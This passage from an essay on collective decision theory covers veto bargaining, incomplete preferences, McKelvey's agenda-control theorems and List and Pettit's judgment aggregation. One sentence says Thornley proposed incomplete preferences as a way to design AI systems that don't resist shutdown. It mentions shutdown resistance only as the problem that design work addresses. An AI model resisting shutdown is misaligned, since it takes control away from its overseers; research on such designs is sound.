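The pizza calculation assumes that John and David agree about the odds. Suppose instead that each expects his own concession to hurt him 60% of the time and the other's concession to help him only 20% of the time. Under a full exchange of vetoes, each expects to gain 0.4 and lose 0.6, and no choice of probabilities makes the deal attractive to both. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) recalls the general result that if the group and its members all maximise expected utility by their own probabilities, a group that respects unanimity can give every member some weight only if they all hold the same beliefs. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds a related obstacle to pooling beliefs. If there are only two possible outcomes and two members disagree about their probabilities, no weighting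 of their views leaves both better off by their own measure. Wentworth and Lorell answer that people who disagree can also bet with one another or sell each other insurance, which might make up the difference, but they don't work out how.

Bargaining can also fail among members who agree about the odds. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that rational parties with private information cannot always complete a trade that would benefit both. In the pizza case, David has a reason to exaggerate his dislike of pepperoni, since that would get him better terms. Writing contracts also takes time and money, and a member may dislike the process.

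Another commenter raises the problem of irreversible choices. If a rescue boat has room for only one of two castaways, neither will sign a deal that saves the other, and they may fight instead. The reply is that a swap nobody can reverse is an offer with zero probability, so there is no chain of swaps to profit from. This preserves the theorem, but it implies that a contract is less useful when decisions are final. Board members who argue over small budget items every year have many concessions to trade, but they may have none in a single vote on whether to sell the company.

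### Thornley's reply

Thornley, who had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, had a practical reason to dispute the argument. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley accepts that John and David miss gains but blames their decision rule, which compares each offer only with what they already hold. Thornley argues that a chooser with the same gaps in its preferences could look ahead. Thornley's "Caprice Rule" forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by all of the chooser's utility functions and better by at least one. The chooser may pick arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

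Suppose a shop will swap mushroom only for anchovy, and then anchovy only for pepperoni. A chooser who follows the rule won't stay with mushroom, because they could get pepperoni. The rule doesn't force a choice between pepperoni and anchovy, so the chooser can avoid dominated outcomes and still have a preference gap between those two.

Thornley argues that choosers who foresee the trades can follow the rule without a contract, while those who don't foresee them never learn what they missed, so nothing pushes them to change their preferences. Wentworth replies that someone can plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answers that such a chooser can treat the future as a gamble. If anchovy has a 50% chance of leading to an offer of pepperoni, the chooser can compare mushroom with that gamble and reject whichever is worse by every utility function. Wentworth still suspects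 that small, tidy decision trees make the rule look better than it would in a world full of possible trades.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a version of Thornley's claim that doesn't depend on the size of the decision tree. A chooser who reasons backwards with a rule of this kind never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Petersen also addresses the worry that such a chooser's arbitrary picks will accumulate until its preferences are complete in practice. The theorems show that if the chooser doesn't know what options lie ahead, some sets of options always stay unranked.

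Gustafsson objects that the Caprice Rule asks people to let lost options guide them. Someone who turned down A earlier and now faces a choice between B and a slightly worse version of A has no reason to rule out the worse version, because A is no longer available. An individual might answer that sticking to a policy is reason enough. That answer is harder for a committee to give. Once John has let the anchovy through, David has the topping he prefers and good reason to veto the pepperoni. John foresees this, so he vetoes the anchovy, and the pair stay with mushroom even though both looked ahead. To follow the rule, they would have to bind David in advance not to veto the pepperoni.

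So Thornley's rule also requires a contract when it is applied to a committee rather than a single mind, but the contract can be much smaller. John and David need only agree on this evening's two swaps, and can leave anchovy and pepperoni unranked at all other times. Thornley's reply therefore seems to rebut the claim that avoiding dominated outcomes requires a utility function, but not the claim that members with vetoes need binding agreements.

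### What each side would predict

If Wentworth, Lorell and Soares are right, a veto body with capable members will settle on stable terms of exchange between their interests. A small improvement to one of two deadlocked options should then break the deadlock, because the body would treat the options as tied. Brokers should also be able to earn a fee by arranging the deals. One commenter imagines an entrepreneur offering Bay Area residents who keep vetoing each other's building projects a contract in which each gives up the veto with some probability. Wentworth and Lorell challenge most economists' view that real markets do not behave like a single maximiser, arguing that if this view is correct, there is money to be made by writing the missing contracts.

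If Thornley is right, members will make package deals when they can foresee a joint gain, and will leave the remaining gaps alone. A slightly better offer would often fail to end a deadlock, and two bodies with identical members could keep making different choices because they had different starting points. The obstacles to bargaining are a reason to expect the same of most existing bodies, especially those that decide large, final questions among people who distrust one another.

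An observer can distinguish a committee so divided that it refuses every proposal from one whose members have traded away their vetoes at stable rates by how each responds when circumstances change. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribe agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They exclude trivial cases, in which the group acts the same way whatever the circumstances. This would exclude the divided committee, but the committee that trades vetoes could qualify as an agent, with goals that none of its members holds alone.

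## Theorems on agenda control

Most committees decide by majority vote and give no single member a veto. If majority preferences cycle, the agenda setter (the person or body that decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order) can influence the result. Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that this influence could in principle be almost unlimited. Later theorists found that voters' foresight and procedural rules can restrain the setter. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) showed that foresight often gives no protection against a setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote.

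### The spatial model and Plott's condition

McKelvey used the spatial model of voting, in which each policy is a point and each voter has an ideal point. In its simplest version, a voter always prefers the policy closer to their ideal point. If policies differ in only one respect, these preferences are single-peaked, so with an odd number of voters the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner. It is also the only policy in the core, the set of options that no majority would vote to replace.

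A core is much rarer when policies differ in two respects. Suppose five directors are setting budgets for research and advertising. Their ideal plans, in millions of dollars with research first, are (5, 5), (4, 5), (6, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 6). The plan (5, 5) is in the core because any other plan is further from the central director's ideal and from at least one ideal in each opposite pair, so at least three directors would vote against the change.

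Plott showed in 1967 that a core in two dimensions requires this kind of balance. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, states the condition for an odd number of voters with different ideal points. One voter's ideal point must lie at the core policy, and the others must form pairs on opposite sides of it, with each pair on a straight line through it.

A small change upsets the balance. If the director at (6, 5) comes to want 5.2 for advertising, three directors will prefer the plan (4.99, 5.1) to (5, 5), and a majority will also prefer some alternative to every other plan. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, concluded that even modest differences in taste rule out a majority equilibrium in such problems, and that the known conditions for one were probably not much weaker than complete unanimity. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar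 (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, proved that an equilibrium in a very large electorate requires a similar balance, where the voters who want to move policy in any set of directions exactly balance those who want to move it in the opposite directions.

### McKelvey's theorem

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows that if there is no core and the members vote sincerely, a setter can lead them from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

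Suppose three directors have ideal budgets, in thousands of dollars, of (100, 100), (140, 100) and (100, 140), and the current plan is (110, 110). The setter draws a line through two directors' ideal points and finds the mirror image of the current plan on the other side. Both directors are as far from the mirror image as from the current plan, so they prefer a proposal slightly closer to the line than the mirror image over the current plan.

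| Vote | Current plan | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (110, 110) | (129, 129) | Directors 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (129, 129) | (129, 72) | Directors 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (129, 72) | (72, 72) | Directors 1 and 3 |
| 4 | (72, 72) | (167, 167) | Directors 2 and 3 |

The board ends up spending $334,000, although no director wanted to spend more than $240,000. All three directors prefer the original plan to the final one, so a fifth vote could restore it unanimously and complete a cycle.

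The general proof uses the same kind of step. Without a core, every policy loses to some other policy further from the centre of the voters' ideal points. A setter can therefore keep moving the policy outwards until it is so remote that a majority prefers the setter's target, and then propose the target. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to preferences that don't depend on distance, provided that they are continuous and no two voters have identical preferences over any small region. He also noted that the final policy can be worse for every voter than another available policy.

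### What the theorem leaves open

McKelvey proved that these paths exist, but he did not prove that real votes follow them. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, reported that some scholars concluded from such results that a science of politics was impossible. Miller, however, points out that actual political decisions appear quite predictable and stable.

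In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list the conditions the setter needs and credit McKelvey with recognising most of them. The setter must know every voter's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, however different from one another. The voters must vote sincerely and support even tiny improvements. In the first vote above, for example, directors 2 and 3 agree to a plan only about $600 closer to their ideals than the old one.

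Feld and his co-authors also found a limit on how far the setter can move a group's policy. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. It shrinks to a point if there is a core, and its radius measures how far the group departs from Plott's balance. No single vote can move policy more than two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than it was before.

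The three directors' yolk has a radius of about $12,000, which is large compared with the distances between their ideal points, so the setter can move policy far in four votes. Feld and his co-authors expect the yolk to be small relative to the spread of ideal points in larger groups. A setter who wanted an extreme policy would then need many votes, with proposals that jumped back and forth across the centre. Moving inwards is much easier, because the setter can reach any policy closer to the centre than the current one in at most two votes.

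A limit on the size of each change restrains the setter further. In one example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current policy. A policy 10 units from the centre can move outwards by at most about 0.6 in the next vote, and a policy 30 units out by at most 0.2.

### Fixed agendas and the uncovered set

If an agenda setter has to announce the whole agenda before voting begins, sophisticated voters can work out where each vote will lead. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that the setter then cannot obtain any policy that the status quo covers. One policy covers another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats.

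The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers. Each of them beats every other policy either directly or through one intermediate policy. In the spatial model, the set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. If the status quo is extreme, a setter with a fixed agenda can end up somewhat outside the set, but never more than four yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than the status quo.

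McKelvey's *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986) found that three quite different institutions lead to outcomes in the uncovered set: two-candidate competition in a large electorate, cooperation in a small committee, and sophisticated voting in a legislature whose members create the agenda through their own actions. This suggests that a majority can have a fairly stable range of outcomes even when it has no stable ranking of policies.

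But Shepsle and Weingast's result covers only amendment agendas, in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* shows that other kinds of agenda, which Congress and many committees also use, give the setter more influence, even over strategic voters.

### Rules that create stability

Some procedures stop the cycle by keeping certain proposals off the agenda. In 1979, Shepsle called the resulting policy a structure-induced equilibrium, meaning that the rules keep it stable even though a majority would prefer something else.

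Suppose the three directors must vote on research and advertising separately. The median ideal for each budget is 100, so the board settles on (100, 100). Directors 2 and 3 prefer (110, 110), but under this rule no one can propose changing both budgets together.

The outcome also depends on how the rule defines the issues. If the board instead votes on total spending and on the difference between the two budgets, the medians are 240 and 0, which gives (120, 120). The directors' preferences are the same in both cases, so preferences alone cannot explain the difference in spending.

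Another rule, normal in British and American parliamentary procedure, puts the status quo into the final vote. Feld and his co-authors explain that the final choice must then be either the status quo or something that beats it directly. The setter can do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), Shepsle and Weingast concluded more generally that majority preferences alone are a poor guide to how an institution will decide.

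### A setter who proposes in real time

Shepsle and Weingast's setter has to fix the agenda in advance, but Ali and colleagues let the setter see the result of each vote before choosing the next proposal. The policy that wins each vote becomes the default for the next round, and the body adopts whatever wins the last round. The setter has no vote and cannot commit to later proposals. Voters are sophisticated, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

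Their main example has three voters and four policies.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |

A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The default is Z, the setter's least favourite policy. All three voters rank Z above W, the setter's favourite.

If the voters are sincere, the setter can propose Y, then X, then W, and each proposal will pass. If they are sophisticated and the setter must announce the agenda in advance, the setter cannot get W, because Z covers W. Z beats both W and X, the only policy that W beats. The best outcome the setter can get is X, by announcing a vote on X followed by a vote on Y. Voters 1 and 2 then accept X in the first vote because rejecting it would lead to Y.

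With three rounds and no fixed agenda, the setter gets W by making the same proposals that would work on sincere voters. In the last round, the setter will propose their favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default, so a default of Z would lead to Y, a default of Y to X, and a default of X to W. Knowing this, the voters can work out the second round.

- If the default is Z and they accept Y, the last round will give them X. If they reject Y, it will give them Y anyway. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X, so Y passes and the result is X.
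- If the default is Y and they accept X, the last round will give them W. If they reject X, it will give them X anyway. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so X passes and the result is W.

In the opening round, accepting Y therefore leads to W, while keeping Z leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y. The same comparison decides all three votes.

| Round | Proposal and default | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | Sincere votes in favour | Sophisticated votes in favour |
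|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y against Z | W | X | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | X against Y | W | X | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | W against X | W | X | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Voter 1 first votes for their worst policy over their best, and Voter 3 does the same in the second round. Neither makes a mistake, because by then Z can no longer be the final result.

All three voters would do better by rejecting every proposal and keeping Z, but they can't rely on one another to do so. If Z survived until the last round, the setter would propose Y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it. Voters 2 and 3 can't protect Y either, because voter 2 would join voter 1 in replacing it with X at the end. A binding agreement to reject every proposal would solve the problem, and so would giving voter 1 a veto. Ali and colleagues don't settle how far voting blocs could weaken a setter.

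In another equilibrium of the same game, the setter reaches W in one step by proposing it in the first round. It passes because voters 1 and 3 know that rejecting it would lead to X. The minutes would then show a majority choosing W over Z, although every voter prefers Z.

### The manipulability condition

Ali and colleagues call a set of policies and preferences manipulable if every policy except the setter's favourite has an alternative that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to it. The example is manipulable because Y is such an alternative to Z, X to Y, and W to X.

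Their main theorem covers any finite list of policies where nobody is indifferent between any two. If the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one, the setter obtains their favourite policy in every equilibrium from every starting point if and only if the condition holds. Three rounds are therefore enough for four policies. In an equilibrium here, nobody has a reason to change their strategy at any stage, assuming that each voter votes as if their vote will decide the result.

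The proof extends the reasoning in the example. With one round left, the setter can make one improvement that a majority will accept. With two rounds left, the voters know the result of rejecting a proposal, and the setter can offer a path to something that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Each extra round adds another improvement until none remains. If the condition holds, the setter's favourite policy is the only one that cannot be improved in this way.

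Suppose voter 1 ranks X above W. A majority then prefers X to W, so the setter cannot improve on X with any proposal that a majority will accept. The result is X no matter how many further rounds the setter adds. When the condition fails in this way, the setter may benefit from being able to commit in advance. In another of the paper's examples, a setter could obtain W by threatening to propose Y if the voters rejected W. Without a commitment, the voters ignore the threat because they know that the setter would prefer to propose X after a rejection.

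The condition also connects a setter's power with majority cycles. If majority preferences over these policies were transitive, there would be a Condorcet winner, and no majority would vote to replace it in the last round. The setter would then be sure of getting their favourite policy only if it was the Condorcet winner. Cycles give the setter more chances to find acceptable improvements, although a cycle alone doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

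### Three dimensions and side payments

A short list of policies may or may not be manipulable. In the spatial model, manipulability almost always holds if policies vary in three or more dimensions. The exceptions require an unlikely alignment, such as four ideal points lying in one plane in three dimensions.

To see why, suppose the current policy is 100 units from the setter's ideal point. A sideways step of 1 unit takes the setter only about 0.005 units further away. With three dimensions, the sideways directions form a plane, and unless the ideal points line up unusually, a majority will want to move in at least one of those directions. The setter can propose a small step in that direction and add a much smaller step towards their own ideal. The second step outweighs the setter's loss from the first and is too small to lose the majority.

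This argument can fail with fewer dimensions. With one dimension, the setter and a majority cannot agree to change any policy that lies between the setter's ideal and the median voter's. With two, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose. A setter in that position can benefit from adding a third issue, even one on which current policy already suits the setter. Three dimensions are enough for the argument to hold even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very different. But under a fixed agenda, the setter could change very little if the voters' ideals were very close together.

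Side payments have a similar effect. If money can be redistributed, the setter can improve on any policy that leaves a voter with something to lose by taking from that voter and sharing the proceeds with everyone else. The setter can get everything they want within three rounds under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. The theorem extends to stricter majorities, with more rounds, provided that no voter has a veto.

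The setter only needs to be able to offer these payments, and in equilibrium gives no one a benefit. In the paper's example of public projects, the setter secures every project, which can include projects that cost more than they are worth, keeps the benefits and leaves the voters to pay.

### Deadlines

The theorem also depends on the voters knowing which round is the last. Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014) studied setters who can keep proposing indefinitely. Ali and colleagues apply Anesi and Seidmann's model to their four policies, with the rule that discussion ends when the voters reject a proposal or the setter proposes the current default.

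If the body reached X, the setter would propose W, and voters 1 and 3 would accept it. Voters 2 and 3 foresee this and prefer Y to W, so they refuse to move from Y to X. A body that starts with Z moves to Y and stays there. With a deadline, the setter could offer X in the last round, and the voters could trust that it would be final.

For any finite list of policies without ties, the setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with no deadline. This gives the setter a reason to invent a deadline, perhaps by creating a sense of crisis or tying the proposal to a measure that can't wait, such as raising the government debt limit. Ali and colleagues argue that known deadlines are common anyway. For example, a legislature cannot keep negotiating this year's budget after the year has ended.

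### The goal behind the decisions

A body with cyclic majority preferences can therefore make choices that follow one person's consistent goal. Suppose the three voters face the same four policies every year, with the same setter and three rounds of voting but a different default each time. They adopt W every year. An observer who assumed that the body wants W could predict its decisions and would find no cycle in them. The outcome also doesn't depend on the starting point, which is part of what Arrow wanted from a group ranking.

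The goal belongs to the setter, much as it would under a dictatorship, although a majority has approved every decision. With the same voters and rules, a new setter who ranked the policies Z, X, Y, W would obtain Z from every default. For each of the four policies, there is some ranking that would enable a setter to obtain it from every default.

One coherence test is that a body should not choose an outcome when every member prefers another available one. This body fails if only the three voters count as members, since they all prefer Z to W, but it passes if the setter counts too. For an outsider worried about what the body will do, the setter's aims may matter more than the voters' failure to agree on a ranking.

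Real setters may know less about their colleagues than the theorem assumes, and real voters may look only a step or two ahead. Laboratory tests and the history of legislatures can help show whether they do. The theorem also assumes that one person with consistent preferences controls the agenda. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when a committee controls it. If that committee decides by majority vote, its own preferences may cycle, and the larger body may then have no consistent goal to follow.

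## Theorems on collective judgments and group agents

Courts, promotion committees and boards often have to give reasons for their decisions, and majority votes on the reasons can contradict the vote on the decision even when nobody manipulates the agenda.

### A court that contradicts itself

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

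| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the law correctly. The court as a whole finds a valid contract and a breach, yet rules that the defendant isn't liable. This happens because different majorities support the two findings, and only judge 3 belongs to both.

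The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations to Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Kornhauser and Sager saw a choice between two procedures. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and the breach and deduce the verdict, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on liability, and the defendant is not liable.

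The procedures can also disagree when either of two reasons is enough. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which an appellant gets a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges favour a retrial, but premise-based voting denies it because only one judge accepts each ground. When the procedures disagree, premise-based voting gives a yes if every condition must hold and a no if one is enough.

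The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that any group that takes positions on connected questions can face this problem, which he called the discursive dilemma. The questions can come up at different meetings. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, a majority against those cuts would contradict the earlier decisions, even though the party decided nothing inconsistent at any single meeting.

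### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the dilemma. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people that must judge at least two separate propositions and whether both are true. It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (the member never accepts both a proposition and its negation) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from what he or she accepts). List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee group judgments with the same three properties while meeting three further conditions.

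1. Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that such members could hold.
2. Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
3. Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The contract case provides nearly the whole proof. Exactly two judges accept each of three propositions: that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant isn't liable. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court must therefore accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

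The proof extends to a larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one judge accepting both premises and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. With an even number, the judges can split equally over liability, and a rule that treats both answers alike must accept both or neither.

### Which questions cause trouble

A minimal conflict is a set of propositions that can't all be true, though dropping any one of them would make the rest consistent. As List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, majority voting can produce a contradiction only if the questions allow a minimal conflict among three or more propositions. Any two majorities share a member, so two conflicting propositions could both win a majority only if that member accepted both. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so three conflicting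 propositions can each win a majority even when every member is consistent.

Condorcet's cycle fits this description. "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" form a minimal conflict of three propositions, and each can have majority support.

Systematicity is the most debatable of List and Pettit's conditions, because a court might have good reason to use different rules for different questions. Later theorists replaced it with independence, which requires only that the group's judgment on each proposition depend on the members' judgments on that proposition. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) proved that if the questions are connected closely enough, the only independent rule that respects unanimous judgments and always gives complete and consistent results is a dictatorship. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, Dokow and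 Holzman (2010) identified exactly which sets of questions lead to this result.

Their main requirement is that a chain of deductions can lead from any answer on any question to any answer on any other, where each step may take further answers as given. The contract case does not meet this requirement because no step leads from a no to a yes. A yes can lead to another yes, since a breach implies liability if the contract is valid. A yes can also lead to a no, since a valid contract implies no breach if the defendant isn't liable.

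The court can use this gap by answering yes to a question only if all the judges do, and no otherwise. In the example it would find no contract, no breach and no liability. This rule never produces a contradiction, because all the judges answer yes on liability exactly when they all answer yes on both premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists the court's questions among those that force a dictatorship under these conditions, but the unanimity rule is a counterexample. The rule isn't much of an improvement on dictatorship, though. Dokow and Holzman report that the only other rules available require unanimity within some fixed set of judges and ignore everyone else, much like Gibbard's oligarchies.

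Suppose the judges must also say whether at least one of the two premises holds, perhaps because this determines who pays the legal costs. If the answer is yes, then "no contract" implies "breach", so a negative answer to one question requires a positive answer to another. Dokow and Holzman show that, with this question added, dictatorship is the only independent rule that respects unanimity.

The chains spread power from one question to another. Suppose a camp of judges prevails on one proposition against everyone else, and that proposition implies a second if certain facts hold. Suppose also that the camp accepts both propositions, the other judges reject both, and everyone accepts the facts. The court then accepts the first proposition and the facts, so it must accept the second, and the camp prevails on that one too. If the chains connect every answer to every other, the same camps prevail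 on every question, and repeatedly splitting them, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem, leaves a camp of one judge.

Questions connected only by "not" and "if and only if" are a strange exception. Suppose three judges must decide whether one witness lied, whether another lied, and whether the answer is the same for both. The court can avoid contradictions by accepting each proposition that an odd number of judges accept. But a proposition then passes with one supporter and fails with two, and Dokow and Holzman call this solution "narrow and unattractive".

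Arrow's theorem follows from these results if we treat each comparison between two options as a yes-or-no question and replace the law of contract with transitivity. Arrow's independence condition becomes independence between questions, and weak Pareto becomes respect for unanimity. With three or more options, the comparisons are connected closely enough to force a dictatorship. This derivation covers rankings without ties, and Dietrich and List note that their approach gives a slightly weaker theorem when ties are possible. They suspect that deriving the theorems on judgments from Arrow's framework would not be easy. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's result to rules that need not respect unanimity, and its main theorems are formalised in the proof language Lean.

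### Premise-based and conclusion-based voting

A group that wants consistent judgments has to give up one of the conditions. The premise-based procedure violates independence, because the group's verdict no longer depends on what the judges think the verdict should be. The procedure guarantees consistency if the premises are logically independent of one another, but it can force a group to do something every member opposes.

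In an example from List and Pettit, the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
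| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Premise-based voting commits the workers to the sacrifice. Their collective judgments then pass the consistency test, but the company fails the test that forbids choosing an outcome when every member prefers the same available alternative.

The members must also agree on what counts as a premise. A member who is sure that the company can't afford the guard may take that as a premise and conclude that one of the three conditions must fail.

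The conclusion-based procedure would let the workers keep their pay rise, but the group would have no collective view on the reasons. A court that used it could announce that the defendant isn't liable but couldn't explain why, since a majority rejects each possible explanation. Pettit considers this a serious fault, because people can't properly challenge or justify a decision if the reasons given for it are inconsistent. The procedure also leaves little to guide the next case involving the same kind of contract.

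### Fixed priority, supermajorities and a single decider

Premise-based voting is one version of a broader method in which the group considers questions in a fixed order and decides each by majority unless its earlier answers already settle it. The order can determine the result, as in the contract case.

| Order of questions | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Yes | Yes | Yes (deduced) |
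| Contract, liability, breach | Yes | No (deduced) | No |
| Breach, liability, contract | No (deduced) | Yes | No |

Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore choose which majority to overrule. A fixed order may be justified if some questions are more basic than others, as constitutional questions are more basic than questions of ordinary law. Otherwise it gives an agenda setter the kind of influence that McKelvey and his successors studied.

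One way to avoid ranking the questions is to choose the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the members' own. In the contract case, this method produces a three-way tie, which the court would still need some way to break. Each row of the table above involves four disagreements with the judges' individual answers, and rejecting all three propositions involves five.

A group can avoid contradictions by requiring a large enough supermajority. If the largest minimal conflict contains k propositions, each accepted proposition needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. In the contract case k is 3, so each finding needs more than two-thirds. Any three groups of that size share at least one judge, so three conflicting findings could all pass only if some judge accepted all three. Eleven votes out of twelve can't prevent a cycle among twelve options, because the same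 formula requires more than eleven-twelfths.

The drawback of a supermajority threshold is that it leaves many questions open. On a court of nine, a finding would need seven votes. Seven judges could find a contract and seven a breach while only five found both. The court would then accept both premises but leave liability undecided. If it had to accept whatever its findings imply, it would hold the defendant liable on five votes and so would no longer apply the same threshold to every question. List reports that, for closely connected questions, oligarchies are again the only rules that satisfy independence and respect unanimity if the group must accept what its judgments imply but may leave questions open.

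Letting one person decide removes the contradictions but gives up anonymity. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which this person steps in only when the members' votes produce a contradiction, and the members can appeal. They think company directors implicitly have a role like this, checked by the possibility of a shareholder revolt. The more often the votes produce contradictions, the more the group's judgments will depend on one person's views.

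A group needs none of these devices if its members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Majority judgments are then consistent, and with an odd number of members, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition. The three judges can't be lined up this way, but discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, as it might bring preferences closer to being single-peaked.

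### List and Pettit's argument for group agents

List and Pettit built a theory of group agency on these results, most fully in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an agent can't act reliably on its beliefs and goals unless its judgments on connected questions are reasonably consistent. The same mathematics applies to goals, because accepting a proposition can mean wanting it to be true instead of believing it.

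The theorems imply that a group that decides such questions by a separate vote on each can't generally meet this standard without something like a dictatorship. List and Pettit (2008), in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgment on one proposition must depend on its members' whole sets of judgments.

Two courts that both use premise-based voting illustrate the difference. The first is the court in the contract case. In the second, judges 1 and 2 find a valid contract but no breach, and judge 3 again finds both. In each court, only judge 3 thinks the defendant is liable. But the first court holds the defendant liable and the second doesn't, because only the first has a majority for breach. So the judges' individual views on liability aren't enough to determine the court's verdict.

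It follows that a group can hold a judgment that few or none of its members share, as the workers do about their pay rise. According to List and Pettit, this requires no mysterious group mind, because the members' judgments and the group's procedure still determine all of the group's attitudes. They claim that these attitudes form a system of their own, which an observer has to follow to understand the group. After the votes in January and June, for example, the political party has a position on spending even if no member would defend every part of it.

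### Does the consistency belong to the group?

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that List and Pettit infer too much. It takes them to conclude that facts about group agents aren't readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that nobody can predict the former from facts about the members. The paper argues that neither conclusion follows merely because groups often believe what few of their members do, or because a group's belief in one proposition depends on its members' attitudes to others. The contract case supports this objection, since anyone who knows the court's procedure and the judges' views on both premises can work out the verdict.

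List and Pettit can accept this and still hold the weaker claim that nobody can infer the group's view on a question from the members' views on the same question. In practice, an outsider who asked every director about a proposed merger could still be wrong about what the board would do if the board had to follow its earlier policies.

Moen (2023) raises a different problem in *Eliminating Group Agency*, which is that members who care about the outcome can vote strategically. The group's attitudes then reflect what those members want, and there are no contradictions for its mechanism to correct. Suppose the court uses premise-based voting and judge 1 is determined to let the defendant go free. Judge 1 believes that there was a valid contract but votes that there wasn't. The court then finds a breach, no contract and no liability. These findings are consistent and a majority votes for each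 of them, so the court has nothing to correct.

Judge 2 could reason the same way and deny the breach. The court would then reject both premises, although a majority of its members believes each of them. For Moen, this undermines the view that groups are rational agents whose beliefs are generally true, because members can make a group adopt judgments they know to be false. The judges' preferences explain the court's findings. Moen's *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* extends the argument to legislatures and parties, where treating the group as an agent can hide strategic voting and agenda control.

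No choice of procedure fully answers this objection. List cites a theorem that a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation if and only if it is independent and monotonic (extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it). But premise-based voting and fixed priorities avoid contradictions by giving up independence. Defenders of group agency therefore have to rely on members being sincere, either because they have no stake in the outcome or because they value the group's procedure more than a single result. Such sincerity is more plausible for judges than for legislators facing election.

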